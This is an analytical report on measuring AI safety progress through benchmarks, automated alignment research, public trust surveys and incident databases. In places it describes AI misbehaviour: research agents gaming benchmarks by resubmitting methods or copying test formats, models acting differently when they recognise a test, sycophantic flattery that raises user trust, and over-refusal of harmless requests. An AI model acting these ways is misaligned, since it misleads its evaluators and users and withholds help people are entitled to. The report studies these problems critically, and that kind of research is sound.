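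The two studies seem to disagree about bias, probably because they used different questions. In one BBQ question, the model is told that Maria and John often go to the gym together and has to say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. An answer of "John" might reflect prejudice, but it might also just be poor reasoning. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ behaved more like a reasoning test than a bias test. Ren and colleagues had found low correlations for three bias measures, including BBQ's ambiguous questions, but a correlation of 0.77 for BBQ questions that do supply the answer. This matters because accuracy on BBQ is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new commercial model.

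Desai and colleagues also found that safety benchmarks with the same stated purpose often ranked models differently. This was partly because of how they were scored, since benchmarks that used a language model as judge resembled one another more than benchmarks on the same subject did. They caution that the tests aren't necessarily bad, because what counts as safe can depend on the task and the user. Still, a developer can't substitute one bias or refusal score for another.

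A single "safety score" also makes little sense. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks across 134 models and found three separate abilities, which together explained 77% of the variation, compared with 47% for a single ability. Models that were better at refusing harmful requests also refused more harmless ones, and Desai and colleagues found the same trade-off. A company could therefore raise its chatbot's refusal score by making it refuse more requests of all kinds, including a parent's question about which household chemicals are poisonous.

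Wang and colleagues add that a benchmark's correlation with capability can depend on the scoring method. On R-Judge, models' average accuracy across safe and unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU, a test of general knowledge. When the same answers were scored by the share of safe records that a model recognised as safe, the correlation was only 0.16. They also found that similarly capable models from different developers differed considerably in safety. This suggests that developers' choices matter, although the study can't show which ones.

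### Crediting a gain to safety work

Suppose a company's old model scored 60 on a safety benchmark and its new one scores 75. An evaluator compares other models and finds that each extra point of capabilities score goes with 2.6 extra points on the safety benchmark. The new model's capabilities score is 5 points higher than the old one's, so the gain in capability alone predicts a safety score of:

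*60 + 5 × 2.6 = 73*

At most 2 points of the 15-point gain can be credited to safety work, and even those may be due to chance if models of equal capability commonly differ by 3 or 4 points.

The prediction may also be too high. The other models also had safety training, and if the most capable ones had the most, the evaluator has attributed some of its effect to capability. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.70 between TruthfulQA scores and capability even in base models, which have not yet had chat training. This suggests that safety training doesn't fully explain the link between capability and safety scores.

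A more capable model may truly be safer on the measure in question. A chatbot that knows more pharmacology will recommend fewer dangerous doses, and the patient is equally safe whether the improvement came from a safety team or from a bigger model. Ren and colleagues largely accept this objection. They say that if a benchmark measures something worthwhile and scores rise with capability, safety researchers should work instead on problems that ordinary progress won't solve. They add that the same progress gives a model more knowledge useful for weapons, so total risk can rise while truthfulness improves.

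The objection is right about the model, but it doesn't show that the research had an impact. The 13 predicted points benefit users, but the company would have gained them without its safety team. Subtracting them can be unfair to safety research when a safety method also makes a model more capable, as RLHF did, because the evaluator would then subtract part of the method's own effect. It is better to train the same starting model with and without the method and compare the results.

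### Automated researchers and ten alignment failures

In an August 2026 Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner set AI agents to work on ten failures, including deception, sycophancy, jailbreaks and privacy violations. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model. Each attempt had about 30 minutes of training on one processor, and the agents could continue for up to 48 hours. They had the names of three to five benchmarks and the model's starting scores, but not the test items.

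Chen and colleagues measured success by the share of the safety gap that a method closed:

*gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)*

If the score is the percentage of safe answers, the share of the gap to a perfect score that a method closes is the same as the relative reduction in failures. A method that raises a score from 60 to 90 closes 75% of the gap, and so does one that raises it from 98 to 99.5. Results from several benchmarks were combined using the geometric mean, which multiplies them together before taking a root. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third gets zero, while an ordinary average would give it 53%. Methods that significantly reduced performance on any of three capability tests were disqualified.

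According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had not been told about. Improvements appeared in nearly every comparison using Petri, an automated audit that puts a model through simulated conversations, and also appeared on models up to 4.7 times larger. These results are much stronger evidence than higher scores on the benchmarks the agents were optimising for. When the agents worked with only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

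The comparison with people is weaker. Chen and colleagues asked 28 safety researchers, who averaged 2.5 years' experience, to spend up to eight hours devising a method for one of the failures. They proposed 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, and the best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, the automated methods closed an average of 85% of the gap over several runs, while six human proposals closed an average of 20%. But Anthropic puts the lead over the best human proposal on deception at only 20%.

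The researchers also could not test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents made roughly 150 attempts per failure. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. Scores are geometric means, so an idea that fails to improve even one benchmark scores zero, and a researcher who had seen that result might have fixed the problem quickly. Chen and colleagues say they treat the results as evidence that agents can find promising methods for people to refine, not as a direct comparison.

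They also warn that the best of 150 noisy scores is biased upwards. If all 150 methods were equally good and random error typically moved each score by 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance.

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, and with about 2,400 training examples, it had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. Anthropic calls this roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its normal alignment training. That figure warrants caution because the early version had already received some alignment training, and the test covered only the ten failures Sonnet 5 was working on, while Anthropic's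 normal training presumably has many other aims.

Chen and colleagues first titled their paper *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, then dropped "reliably" and limited the claim to well-characterised failures. In the later version, they also say that the methods "largely" preserve capability. They acknowledge that the tests are only proxies for misbehaviour in use, and that nobody checked whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks.

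*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated safety research could look convincing while containing errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. Chen and colleagues reply that they judge their methods by benchmarks chosen in advance, not by anyone's impression of the research. This is a good defence against persuasive but useless methods, but it doesn't help if the benchmarks don't measure what matters.

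### Why laboratory gains may not carry over

A model may have been trained on the test, since public benchmarks circulate online and their items can enter training data unintentionally. The model can then learn the right answers to those items without becoming safer on others. Training data that only resembles the test can have a similar effect. In ten of the cheating cases, an agent had built data that copied a benchmark's format.

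Tests also cover fewer situations than real use. On the KaBLE benchmark, described by Stanford HAI, newer models were 95% accurate on questions about someone else's false belief, but only 62.6% accurate when the user held the belief. A test that included only other people's beliefs would not have revealed this problem. On the AILuminate benchmark, several leading models were rated "Good" or "Very Good" in ordinary use, but every model did worse when testers tried to jailbreak it.

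In interviews for *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), five people who build safety benchmarks described a tension between what the benchmarks are for and how useful they are in evaluating real products. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and recommends, among other things, stating what a benchmark cannot measure. Failure rates from real use would help more than such statements.

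A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a model recognises 60% of test items as artificial and fails on 1% of those, but fails on 10% of the items it takes for real requests. Its measured failure rate is:

*0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 10% = 4.6%*

The model's failure rate with real users would be close to 10%. Suppose further training only makes the model better at spotting tests, so that it recognises 90% of them. The measured failure rate would fall to 1.9%, which a paper could report as a 59% reduction in failures, but users would be no safer. In their experiments on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made models more likely to recognise a test. This is a sensible precaution, but it depends on how well the researchers can detect when a model recognises a test.

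Developers choose which results to publish. Suppose a company runs ten safety benchmarks on a new model that is no safer than the old one, and each score is independently as likely to rise as to fall. The probability that at least three scores rise is about 95%, so the company can almost always announce three improvements.

Stanford HAI's 2026 index shows how much room developers have for such choices. It covered seven well-known models from around the end of 2025, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. Nearly all the developers published results on the same few capability benchmarks, but most entries were empty in the index's table of benchmarks for safety and other parts of responsible AI. Only Claude Opus 4.5 had results for more than two of these benchmarks, and only GPT-5.2 had one for StrongREJECT, a test of resistance to jailbreaks.

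Stanford HAI notes that AI companies run their own safety evaluations but rarely publish the results in a form that outsiders can compare. Comparison is sometimes hard, since a measure of fairness that suits a hiring tool may be wrong for a hospital. Companies have less of an excuse with jailbreaks, which a tester can try on any chatbot. If companies named their safety benchmarks before testing a model and then published every score, readers could at least tell whether three improvements came from three tests or from thirty.

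## Surveys of user and public trust

Trust surveys measure people's opinions of AI systems rather than the systems themselves. Governments and companies often treat public trust as a goal, but rising trust doesn't necessarily mean that AI has become safer. People can trust a system that doesn't deserve it, and most survey respondents can't check a system's trustworthiness, meaning the extent to which it behaves as they need it to.

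### How researchers measure trust

The simplest way to measure trust is to ask a single question. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asks Americans how often they think they can trust information generated by AI, with four possible answers from "almost all of the time" to "hardly ever". This question is easy to repeat every year. But one respondent might take "information generated by AI" to mean a recipe, and another the interpretation of a blood test. The answers also can't show whether people's trust matches how accurate AI is. For example, someone who trusted a chatbot "only some of the time" would have judged it fairly well if it were correct 60% of the time.

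A scale combines several questions into one score, so it matters less if a respondent reads one of them oddly. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) uses seven questions about what people are willing to do, such as rely on an AI system's output or give it information about themselves. It uses nine more about whether AI systems are trustworthy, such as whether their output is accurate and they are safe to use.

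Researchers check that the questions in a scale belong together with a statistic called Cronbach's alpha. If all the questions vary equally, it depends on the number of questions, *k*, and the average correlation between them, *r*:

*alpha = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)*

The scales in the Gillespie study had good Cronbach's alphas, between 0.81 and 0.96. For comparison, seven questions with an average correlation of 0.5 have an alpha of 0.875. A high alpha shows only that people answered the questions consistently. Seven questions about enthusiasm for gadgets could have an equally high alpha, so it doesn't establish that the questions measure trust (construct validity).

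A scale can also hide differences between its parts. When Gillespie and colleagues asked about AI in healthcare, 57% of people were willing to share information with it but only 48% to rely on its output. People are used to telling doctors about themselves, so their willingness to share it may have little to do with whether they think the AI is accurate.

The third method is to watch what people do. In a typical experiment, participants make an estimate, see a system's estimate and then give a final one. Researchers can then calculate how far each participant moved towards the system:

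*weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (system's estimate − first estimate)*

Someone who values a used car at $6,000, sees the system's estimate of $8,000 and settles on $7,000 has a weight of advice of 0.5, because they moved halfway to the system's estimate. Weight of advice measures reliance directly, and researchers who know the right answers can see whether people follow good advice more than bad. But people also follow advice because they are tired or because checking would take an hour, so reliance isn't purely a measure of trust.

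Differences in question wording and sampling can shift a survey result by more than most changes over time. According to Stanford HAI, 31% of Americans surveyed by the polling company Ipsos in spring 2025 trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly. In a Pew Research Center survey that same spring, 44% trusted it to regulate AI effectively. Someone who compared results from these two pollsters in different years could therefore report a large change in trust that did not occur.

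### The Melbourne and KPMG study

Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne worked with the accounting and consulting firm KPMG on one of the largest surveys of trust in AI. They surveyed 48,340 people online in 47 countries, just over 1,000 in each, between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. Each person answered the trust questions about one of four subjects, chosen at random: generative AI, AI in healthcare, AI in human resources, or AI in general.

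Of the respondents, 46% were willing to trust AI, although 66% used it regularly. At least 20% therefore used AI regularly without being willing to trust the kind of AI they were asked about. Someone can, for example, use a chatbot to draft emails and still object to AI choosing whom to hire. Willingness to trust was 52% for healthcare, 45% for AI in general, 44% for generative AI and 42% for human resources. Without healthcare, the overall figure would have been about 44%.

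The other 54% consisted of about 35% who were unwilling to trust AI and 19% who were neither willing nor unwilling. The study's press release, Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025), nevertheless described more than half of people as "unwilling" to trust AI.

About 65% of respondents thought AI systems could provide accurate output and a helpful service, while 52% thought they were safe, secure and ethical. The second figure is more relevant to judging safety research, though it measures opinions about safety and isn't evidence that the systems are safe.

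In emerging economies, 57% of people were willing to trust AI, compared with 39% in advanced ones. Nigeria had the highest figure (79%) and Finland the lowest (25%). Part of the gap between the two groups of economies could come from who answers online surveys. In the Indian and Nigerian samples, 87% and 78% of people had a university degree, far above the share in either population, compared with 31% in the German sample. Gillespie and colleagues found that the gap remained after they controlled for age and education. That is reassuring, but these controls can't correct for missing people who never go online, and people in different countries may also use the same seven-point scale differently.

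The 46% isn't an estimate for the world's population either, because each country contributed about the same number of people, so Estonia counts as much as India. Weighting countries by population would probably raise the figure considerably, since 76% of people in the Indian sample and 68% in the Chinese sample were willing to trust AI.

Gillespie and colleagues had surveyed 17 of the countries in late 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT, so they could look for changes:

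| Share of people in 17 countries | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Willing to rely on AI systems | 52% | 43% |
| See AI systems as trustworthy | 63% | 56% |
| Worried about AI systems | 49% | 62% |

Willingness to rely on AI fell in 12 of the 17 countries, and in Japan it halved, from 43% to 21%. The survey included around a thousand people per country, so chance can't plausibly explain the overall fall. But the average answer fell only from 4.3 to 4.0 on a seven-point scale whose midpoint is 4. Many people seem to have shifted from mildly willing to neutral, so the fall in the percentages overstates the change in attitudes.

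Gillespie and colleagues also drew a new sample for each survey, so they can't tell which people changed their minds. The comparison leaves out generative AI, which the 2022 survey didn't cover, and some questions changed between the surveys. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that people learned more about AI's limits by using it and became more careful. That may well be right, but the survey didn't test it. It's also possible that "AI" brought different products to mind after two years of news about chatbots.

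KPMG International, KPMG Australia and the University of Melbourne funded the study, partly through a research partnership on trust between KPMG Australia and the university. The university team says it did the research independently, but KPMG has a commercial interest in the subject. In the press release, one of its executives linked the findings to the firm's "Trusted AI" work for clients. The study found that four in five people would be more willing to trust AI if organisations used safeguards such as independent checks, which firms like KPMG sell. KPMG's interest is a reason to treat that finding with some care, especially since it rests on what people say they would do. The funding is a weaker reason to doubt the low level of trust the study found, because polls with other funders have found low trust too.

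### What newer surveys have found

In March 2026, 21% of Americans told Quinnipiac that they could trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time. A year earlier it was 22%, judging by the answers in The Hill's *Many Americans share mistrust of artificial intelligence*. The newer poll had 1,397 respondents and a margin of error of 3.3 percentage points, so trust hadn't measurably changed. Over the same period, the share using AI for research rose from 37% to 51%. These figures come from The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*, whose headline wrongly implies that trust fell. People's view of AI's effects did worsen, with 55% expecting more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44%.

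AP-NORC (2026), a partnership between the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago, found that Americans had become more confident in AI-generated information and that daily use of chatbots had nearly doubled since 2024, to 11%. Yet 52% thought AI would do more harm than good to society over the next decade, and only 14% thought the opposite.

In an October 2026 poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, a similar majority (57%) called AI bad for society. But 42% called it good, three times the 14% in the AP-NORC survey a few weeks earlier. Opinion can't have changed that much in that time. The questions covered different periods, and almost everyone in the ABC poll chose a side, while about a third of people in the AP-NORC survey chose neither answer.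 When the ABC poll asked about AI's effect on people personally, 50% said it was good and 49% said it was bad.

Other polls ask about trust in companies. A Bentley University and Gallup poll, reported in Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*, found that 27% of Americans trust businesses to use AI responsibly. Morning Consult's *The AI Trust Report* (2026) measures whether people trust an AI brand "to do the right thing". These figures are not interchangeable, because a person might trust a company's motives but find its chatbot unreliable, or the reverse.

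Surveys in other countries can also point in opposite directions. Stanford HAI reports that between 2022 and 2025 Ipsos found more people agreeing that the benefits of AI products outweigh the drawbacks in Germany, France, China and Great Britain. Gillespie and colleagues asked a similar question and found less agreement in all four:

| Country | Ipsos, change in share agreeing, 2022–2025 | Gillespie and colleagues, average score out of 7, 2022 and 2024 |
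|---|---|---|
| Germany | +12 points | 4.1, then 3.8 |
| France | +10 points | 4.1, then 3.7 |
| China | +9 points | 5.4, then 5.2 |
| Great Britain (UK in the second column) | +5 points | 4.0, then 3.8 |

The surveys' results more likely differ because they asked about different uses of AI than because opinion recovered in early 2025, after the Melbourne survey ended. Ipsos asked about "products and services using AI", which may remind people of things they choose to use, while the Melbourne questions also covered AI that helps decide whether someone gets a job. People could cite a large, respectable survey to claim either that trust in AI was rising or that it was falling.

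### Calibrated trust

Even a perfect measure of trust wouldn't show how much trust people should have. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as the attitude that something will help a person achieve their goals when they are uncertain and vulnerable. They argue that designers should aim for appropriate trust rather than more trust. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. People who trust a system too much misuse it, for instance by letting an autopilot handle conditions it wasn't built for, while those who trust it too little miss out on its benefits.

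Lee and See also distinguish calibration from resolution and specificity. Resolution is how much a person's trust changes when the system's ability changes. Specificity is how well trust separates one function or moment from another. Someone who trusts a chatbot's grammar but checks its legal citations has more specific trust than someone who rates their trust in the whole chatbot as seven out of ten. A national survey question can't detect such specific trust, though specific trust is probably the most useful kind for preventing harm.

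In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi and colleagues (2021) add that a person trusts a system to keep to some "contract", such as giving accurate medical information or treating applicants fairly, and that this trust is warranted only if the system's trustworthiness caused it. If a man trusts a medical chatbot because it has a soothing voice, and the chatbot happens to be accurate, his trust matches its performance but is still unwarranted, because he would trust it just as much if a faulty update made it dangerous. This suggests testing for warranted trust by changing how trustworthy the system is and seeing whether people's trust changes with it.

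An invented example shows why more trust isn't always better. A system gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right. At first a user accepts all 80 right answers and 15 of the 20 wrong ones. The developer then makes the system show when it is uncertain, and the user becomes more selective:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 80 of 80 | 78 of 80 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 15 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
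| All answers accepted | 95 | 85 |
| Accepted answers that are right | 84% | 92% |

The user now accepts fewer answers, so a survey might well record a loss of trust. But accepted errors have fallen by more than half, from 15 to 7. The user rejects two more right answers and eight more wrong ones, which is an improvement unless rejecting a right answer does more than four times as much damage as accepting a wrong one. The system's answers are no more accurate than before, but the user can tell more easily which ones to doubt.

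### Raising trust without raising reliability

Flattery can increase users' trust in a chatbot. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) tested how people react to a chatbot that takes their side, a form of sycophancy that some safety benchmarks try to measure. In two experiments with a total of 1,604 participants, some imagined themselves in a dispute in which other people had judged them to be at fault, and others discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Participants who received flattering answers became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated those answers as better and trusted the model more.

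The difference in trust ratings was under 10%, a modest effect, but it came from a single exchange, and a chatbot's users may have hundreds. Because flattery raised trust, a company that trained its chatbot to maximise users' trust would be rewarding it for flattering them.

Explanations can also raise trust. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with a language model's help. Adding an explanation, often listed as a feature of trustworthy AI, made people more likely to rely on the model's answer, whether it was right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources they could check, or when its explanation contradicted itself.

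In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic*, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) retrained five models to sound warmer. The warmer versions' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher on tasks such as giving medical information and rejecting conspiracy theories. The study didn't measure whether people trusted the warmer models more, but if they do, a developer could gain trust by making its product less reliable.

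Flattery doesn't always increase trust. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025), Sun and Wang varied how friendly a chatbot was and whether it adapted its views to the user's, in an experiment with 224 people. Agreeing with the user made a friendly chatbot seem less authentic and lowered trust in it, but made a less friendly one seem more authentic and raised trust. These results may differ from those of Cheng and colleagues because of the subject matter. People are probably better at noticing insincerity in a conversation about opinions than in one about whether they behaved badly, where they want to hear that they didn't.

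In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from what appeared to be an AI search engine. When the system used phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people were less confident in it and agreed with it less often, and their own answers became more accurate. This seems to be partly because they accepted fewer of its wrong answers, though they still accepted some. In a trust survey, the system would have scored worse for using these phrases, even though they helped people answer more accurately.

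These experiments mostly lasted minutes and used models much weaker than those of late 2026. The models' age matters less than it would for a benchmark, because the experiments mainly tested how people respond to tone and presentation. The short length is a bigger problem, because someone who uses a flattering chatbot for a year may discover its mistakes and stop trusting it, or may never notice them.

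### Does rising trust show that safety research works?

The best argument for treating trust as a sign of success is that people notice when a product improves. Someone who found made-up facts in a chatbot's answers every day in 2023 may trust it more now because that happens less often. This may partly explain the increase in confidence that AP-NORC found. The argument is most plausible for tasks where mistakes are obvious, such as writing a program that either runs or crashes.

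Trust surveys are much weaker evidence about the harms that many safety researchers worry about. A user can't tell from a good answer about tax law whether the model would help someone design a pathogen, or whether it behaves differently when it recognises a test. Ordinary users wouldn't notice even a dramatic improvement in these areas.

Trust also varies far more between countries than differences in the systems can explain. The share of people willing to trust AI was more than three times as high in Nigeria as in Finland, although many people in both countries use the same American chatbots. Opinion also differs within countries. In the ABC poll, 51% of Republicans called AI good for society and 63% of Democrats called it bad, though members of the two parties presumably use much the same products.

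Trust in institutions probably explains some of these differences. In Gillespie and colleagues' statistical model, trust was most strongly associated with confidence in the organisations behind AI and the laws that govern it. They also attribute the higher trust in healthcare AI partly to people's trust in doctors. A scandal that damaged trust in doctors might therefore lower trust in medical AI, even if the software stayed the same. However, their data come from a single survey of people's own opinions, and they warn against drawing causal conclusions from it.

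People who use AI more often tend to trust it more, with a correlation of 0.48. Use may build trust, or people who already trust AI may be more willing to use it. But in the 17 countries surveyed twice, the share of employees using AI at work rose from 54% to 67% while willingness to rely on AI fell.

News and marketing can also change trust quickly without changing how safe any model is. The ABC poll followed public warnings about AI from technology leaders, and a third of respondents saw a high risk that AI would lead to human extinction. An advertising campaign could push opinion the other way.

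Among the other causes of changes in trust, honest disclosure is the most awkward because it can make a good safety practice look bad. Suppose two companies each find that their chatbot gives dangerous advice about mixing medicines. One publishes the fault, fixes it and warns its users, while the other says nothing and leaves it in place. Trust will probably fall in the first company but not the second. An evaluator who treated trust as a measure of safety would then rank the companies in the wrong order. OpenAI's admission that it had accidentally graded some models' reasoning during training could lower trust in the same way, although such disclosures are among the most useful evidence outsiders have.

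Falling trust is equally poor evidence that safety research has failed. The number of safety papers grew rapidly between 2022 and 2024, while trust fell in most of the 17 countries. That decline is weak evidence of how the papers affected AI safety, as a rise would have been.

A company could find out much more with an experiment. It could give a more reliable version of its chatbot to a randomly chosen half of its users, keep the tone and appearance the same, and measure how often each group accepts right and wrong answers. If users of the better version accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, the improvement has affected their decisions. If both groups trust the chatbot equally, the users haven't noticed the difference. The company could run a second test that changes only the tone, to see how much trust it can gain without making the chatbot more reliable.

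### What trust data are good for

Trust surveys can help identify people who rely on AI too much, particularly when they ask about behavior. In the Melbourne study, 66% of employees said they had relied on AI output without evaluating it, and 56% said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI. People don't remember their own carelessness perfectly, and the survey doesn't show how serious the mistakes were. Even so, an employer who saw such figures for its own staff would have good reason to require checks on important documents. The finding that 46% of people are willing to trust AI would be of little use to that employer, since many people who say they are wary may still accept whatever answer AI gives them.

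Surveys can also show where over-reliance would do the most harm. The Decoder reports that 20% of Americans in the Quinnipiac poll said they had used AI for medical advice. A follow-up study could ask those people whether they checked the advice, and compare a sample of their conversations with what a doctor would have told them. Unlike a general opinion poll, this would connect trust to the accuracy of the answers people acted on.

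Low trust is sometimes sensible. Quinnipiac's pollsters told The Hill that they found Americans' scepticism reassuring. A patient can reasonably refuse a diagnostic tool that nobody has tested on people her age, and a campaign to raise her trust could hurt her. If the tool has performed well in such tests and she still refuses it, better information might help. An evaluator needs the test results to tell these cases apart.

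People's reasons for distrusting AI also show which problems safety research can address. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a September poll in which Americans tended to doubt that AI companies would manage AI responsibly on their own. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) found that two-thirds doubted that government policy would do so either. Large majorities also thought that AI companies encourage AI use to gain power and replace workers. Reducing chatbot errors wouldn't address those objections, and might strengthen the one about jobs.

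## Incident databases and what their counts record

Incident records are the only widely used indicator that deals with harm itself. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, though each database has its own definition. Most of the figures people quote come from the AI Incident Database, which human editors compile, and the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which software compiles from the news. Both show a steep rise, but an event is counted only after several people or programs have selected it, so the rise could come from more harm, more attention or both.

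### How a harm becomes a record

First, someone has to notice the harm and connect it to an AI system. Someone then has to publish an account of it. Finally, an editor or program has to find the account, decide whether it qualifies, check that the event isn't already in the database, and give it a date. Events drop out along the way:

*recorded incidents = harms × share noticed × share linked to AI × share published × share admitted*

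Suppose AI systems harm 1,000 people in a year. Half of them notice that something went wrong, a fifth of those learn that an AI system was involved, and a tenth of those cases reach the news or a court. If editors admit half of the published cases, the database gains five records. If journalists publish twice as many of the cases the next year, it gains ten, though no more people came to harm. (All these numbers are invented.)

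Incident databases are much more likely to record some harms than others. A mother who pays a fake kidnapper after hearing her daughter's cloned voice learns of the fraud as soon as she reaches her daughter. A job applicant whom a screening program wrongly rejects probably never learns that a program made the decision.

### The edited database

The AI Incident Database opened in 2020. Its editors define an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. They record allegations and don't try to establish whether each one is true.

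*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to look for a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal link between them, real or nearly real harm, and adequate evidence. The test of causation is whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. A legal citation that a chatbot invented counts as an incident once a lawyer files it in court, but usually not if the lawyer catches it in a private draft. A chatbot outage usually doesn't count either, even if it affects thousands of users.

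The rule for near harm affects how well the database can be used to judge safety research. A robot's dangerous movement counts as near harm if a nearby worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down, because then a built-in safeguard has worked. If a manufacturer added automatic shutdown to all its robots, the near misses that workers used to stop would no longer be recorded. The count would fall, as one would hope, but the database wouldn't show how often the shutdown had prevented an injury.

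Editors also separate incidents from reports. A report is a source document, such as a news article or a court filing, and several can describe the same incident. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) counts more than 750 incidents and more than 3,000 reports. Undated slides about the AI Incident Database list 6,173 "AI Incident Reports", a figure that readers could easily mistake for the number of incidents.

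A later lawsuit or recall normally adds a report to an existing incident rather than creating a new one. Deciding where one incident ends and another begins is harder. Paeth and colleagues give the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. An editor could count this as one incident or as one per family. The dates are also unclear. Nobody knows exactly when the faulty parts of the algorithm came into use, and the harm continued after the accusations stopped because some of the families' children had gone into foster care.

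The number of people harmed therefore varies widely between records. One incident involves scammers who used a fake picture of a missing puppy to get money from a Florida couple, while another involves a Taiwanese ring that allegedly used voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people. The count could rise from 200 incidents to 300 while the number of people harmed falls.

### The automated monitor

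OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a daily, largely automated process. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the events that concern AI into incidents (actual harm), hazards (which could plausibly lead to harm) and everything else. The models classify each article separately, and the event takes the majority label. If two of three articles about an event describe only a hazard, the event is labeled a hazard. Another model checks each new event against the ten most similar ones already in the collection and merges any that match.

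The software adds articles to an event for only four days. The OECD warns that later articles are likely to become a separate event, so a story that stays in the news can be counted several times. For example, Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors dates from 2025, but the monitor lists it as an incident of 2 December 2026, apparently because of new coverage that mentioned a Croatian author.

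Many entries are not what most people would call an AI incident. Of 17 entries that the OECD monitor dated 1 or 2 December 2026, nine were hazards and eight were incidents. Seven of the hazards were warnings about AI or advice to take precautions, from sources including Elon Musk, the Greek prime minister and Denmark's central bank. Four of the incidents were lawsuits or settlements. Two days are a small sample, but they show how a campaign that persuaded politicians to talk about AI risk could raise the combined total of incidents and hazards.

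### The totals

Stanford HAI publishes figures from both collections. The AI Incident Database's annual count stayed below 100 until 2022, then reached 233 for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55% in the last year. The OECD's monthly count of incidents peaked at 435 in January 2026, when the six-month average was 326.

| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Human editors | Language models |
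| Sources | News, court filings, official notices, company statements and others | News articles |
| Near misses | Incidents | Hazards, in a separate category |
| Languages | Mostly English | Many |
| Published figure | 362 in 2025 | 435 in January 2026 |

The monitor's average of 326 a month comes to about 3,900 a year, nearly eleven times the edited database's total for 2025. The monitor covers more languages, uses a different definition and can count one long story several times, so the difference doesn't mean that the editors missed ten incidents out of eleven. Many events appear in both sources, so adding the two totals would count those events twice.

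Both collections show a sharp increase, but their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because both depend heavily on journalists. The OECD points out that incidents and hazards have fallen as a share of all AI news, even though their number has grown. Growing interest in AI could therefore explain much of the rise. The falling share can't prove that AI is becoming safer, though. If stories about AI accidents double while stories about AI companies' stock prices triple, accidents will make up a smaller share of the news even if twice as many people are hurt.

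Stanford HAI's survey of business leaders, run with the consulting firm McKinsey, does not depend on journalists. The share of organisations reporting any AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025. Among those reporting incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%, while the share with one or two fell from 42% to 29%. This suggests that incidents became more frequent in the affected organisations without spreading to many new ones. But the organisations may also have become better at spotting incidents, and they may not know about harm to people outside.

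The OECD's combined total for incidents and hazards rose from about 17,629 in mid-September 2026 to 18,935 around 10 November and 19,565 by 2 December, an increase of about 25 a day. The OECD methodology gives an average of about 10 a day in one place and 30 in another, and the rate from these newer totals is much closer to the second figure.

### Why past years keep changing

The total for a past year is never final, according to Our World in Data's *Annual reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2026). Editors of the AI Incident Database date each incident by when it happened, if they can establish that, so an old case they find today is added to an earlier year's total.

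*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists the 148 records that editors added from May to July 2026. At least 37 are dated 2025, and at least ten are dated between 2020 and 2024, including a wrongful arrest in Maryland in June 2021. Stanford HAI published its figure of 362 for 2025 in April, before these additions. The extra 37 would raise it to 399, an increase of about a tenth, unless editors also removed or merged some 2025 records.

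Editors have had less time to add incidents from the most recent year, so its count tends to look too low next to those of earlier years. The fairest comparison uses totals recorded the same length of time after each year ended.

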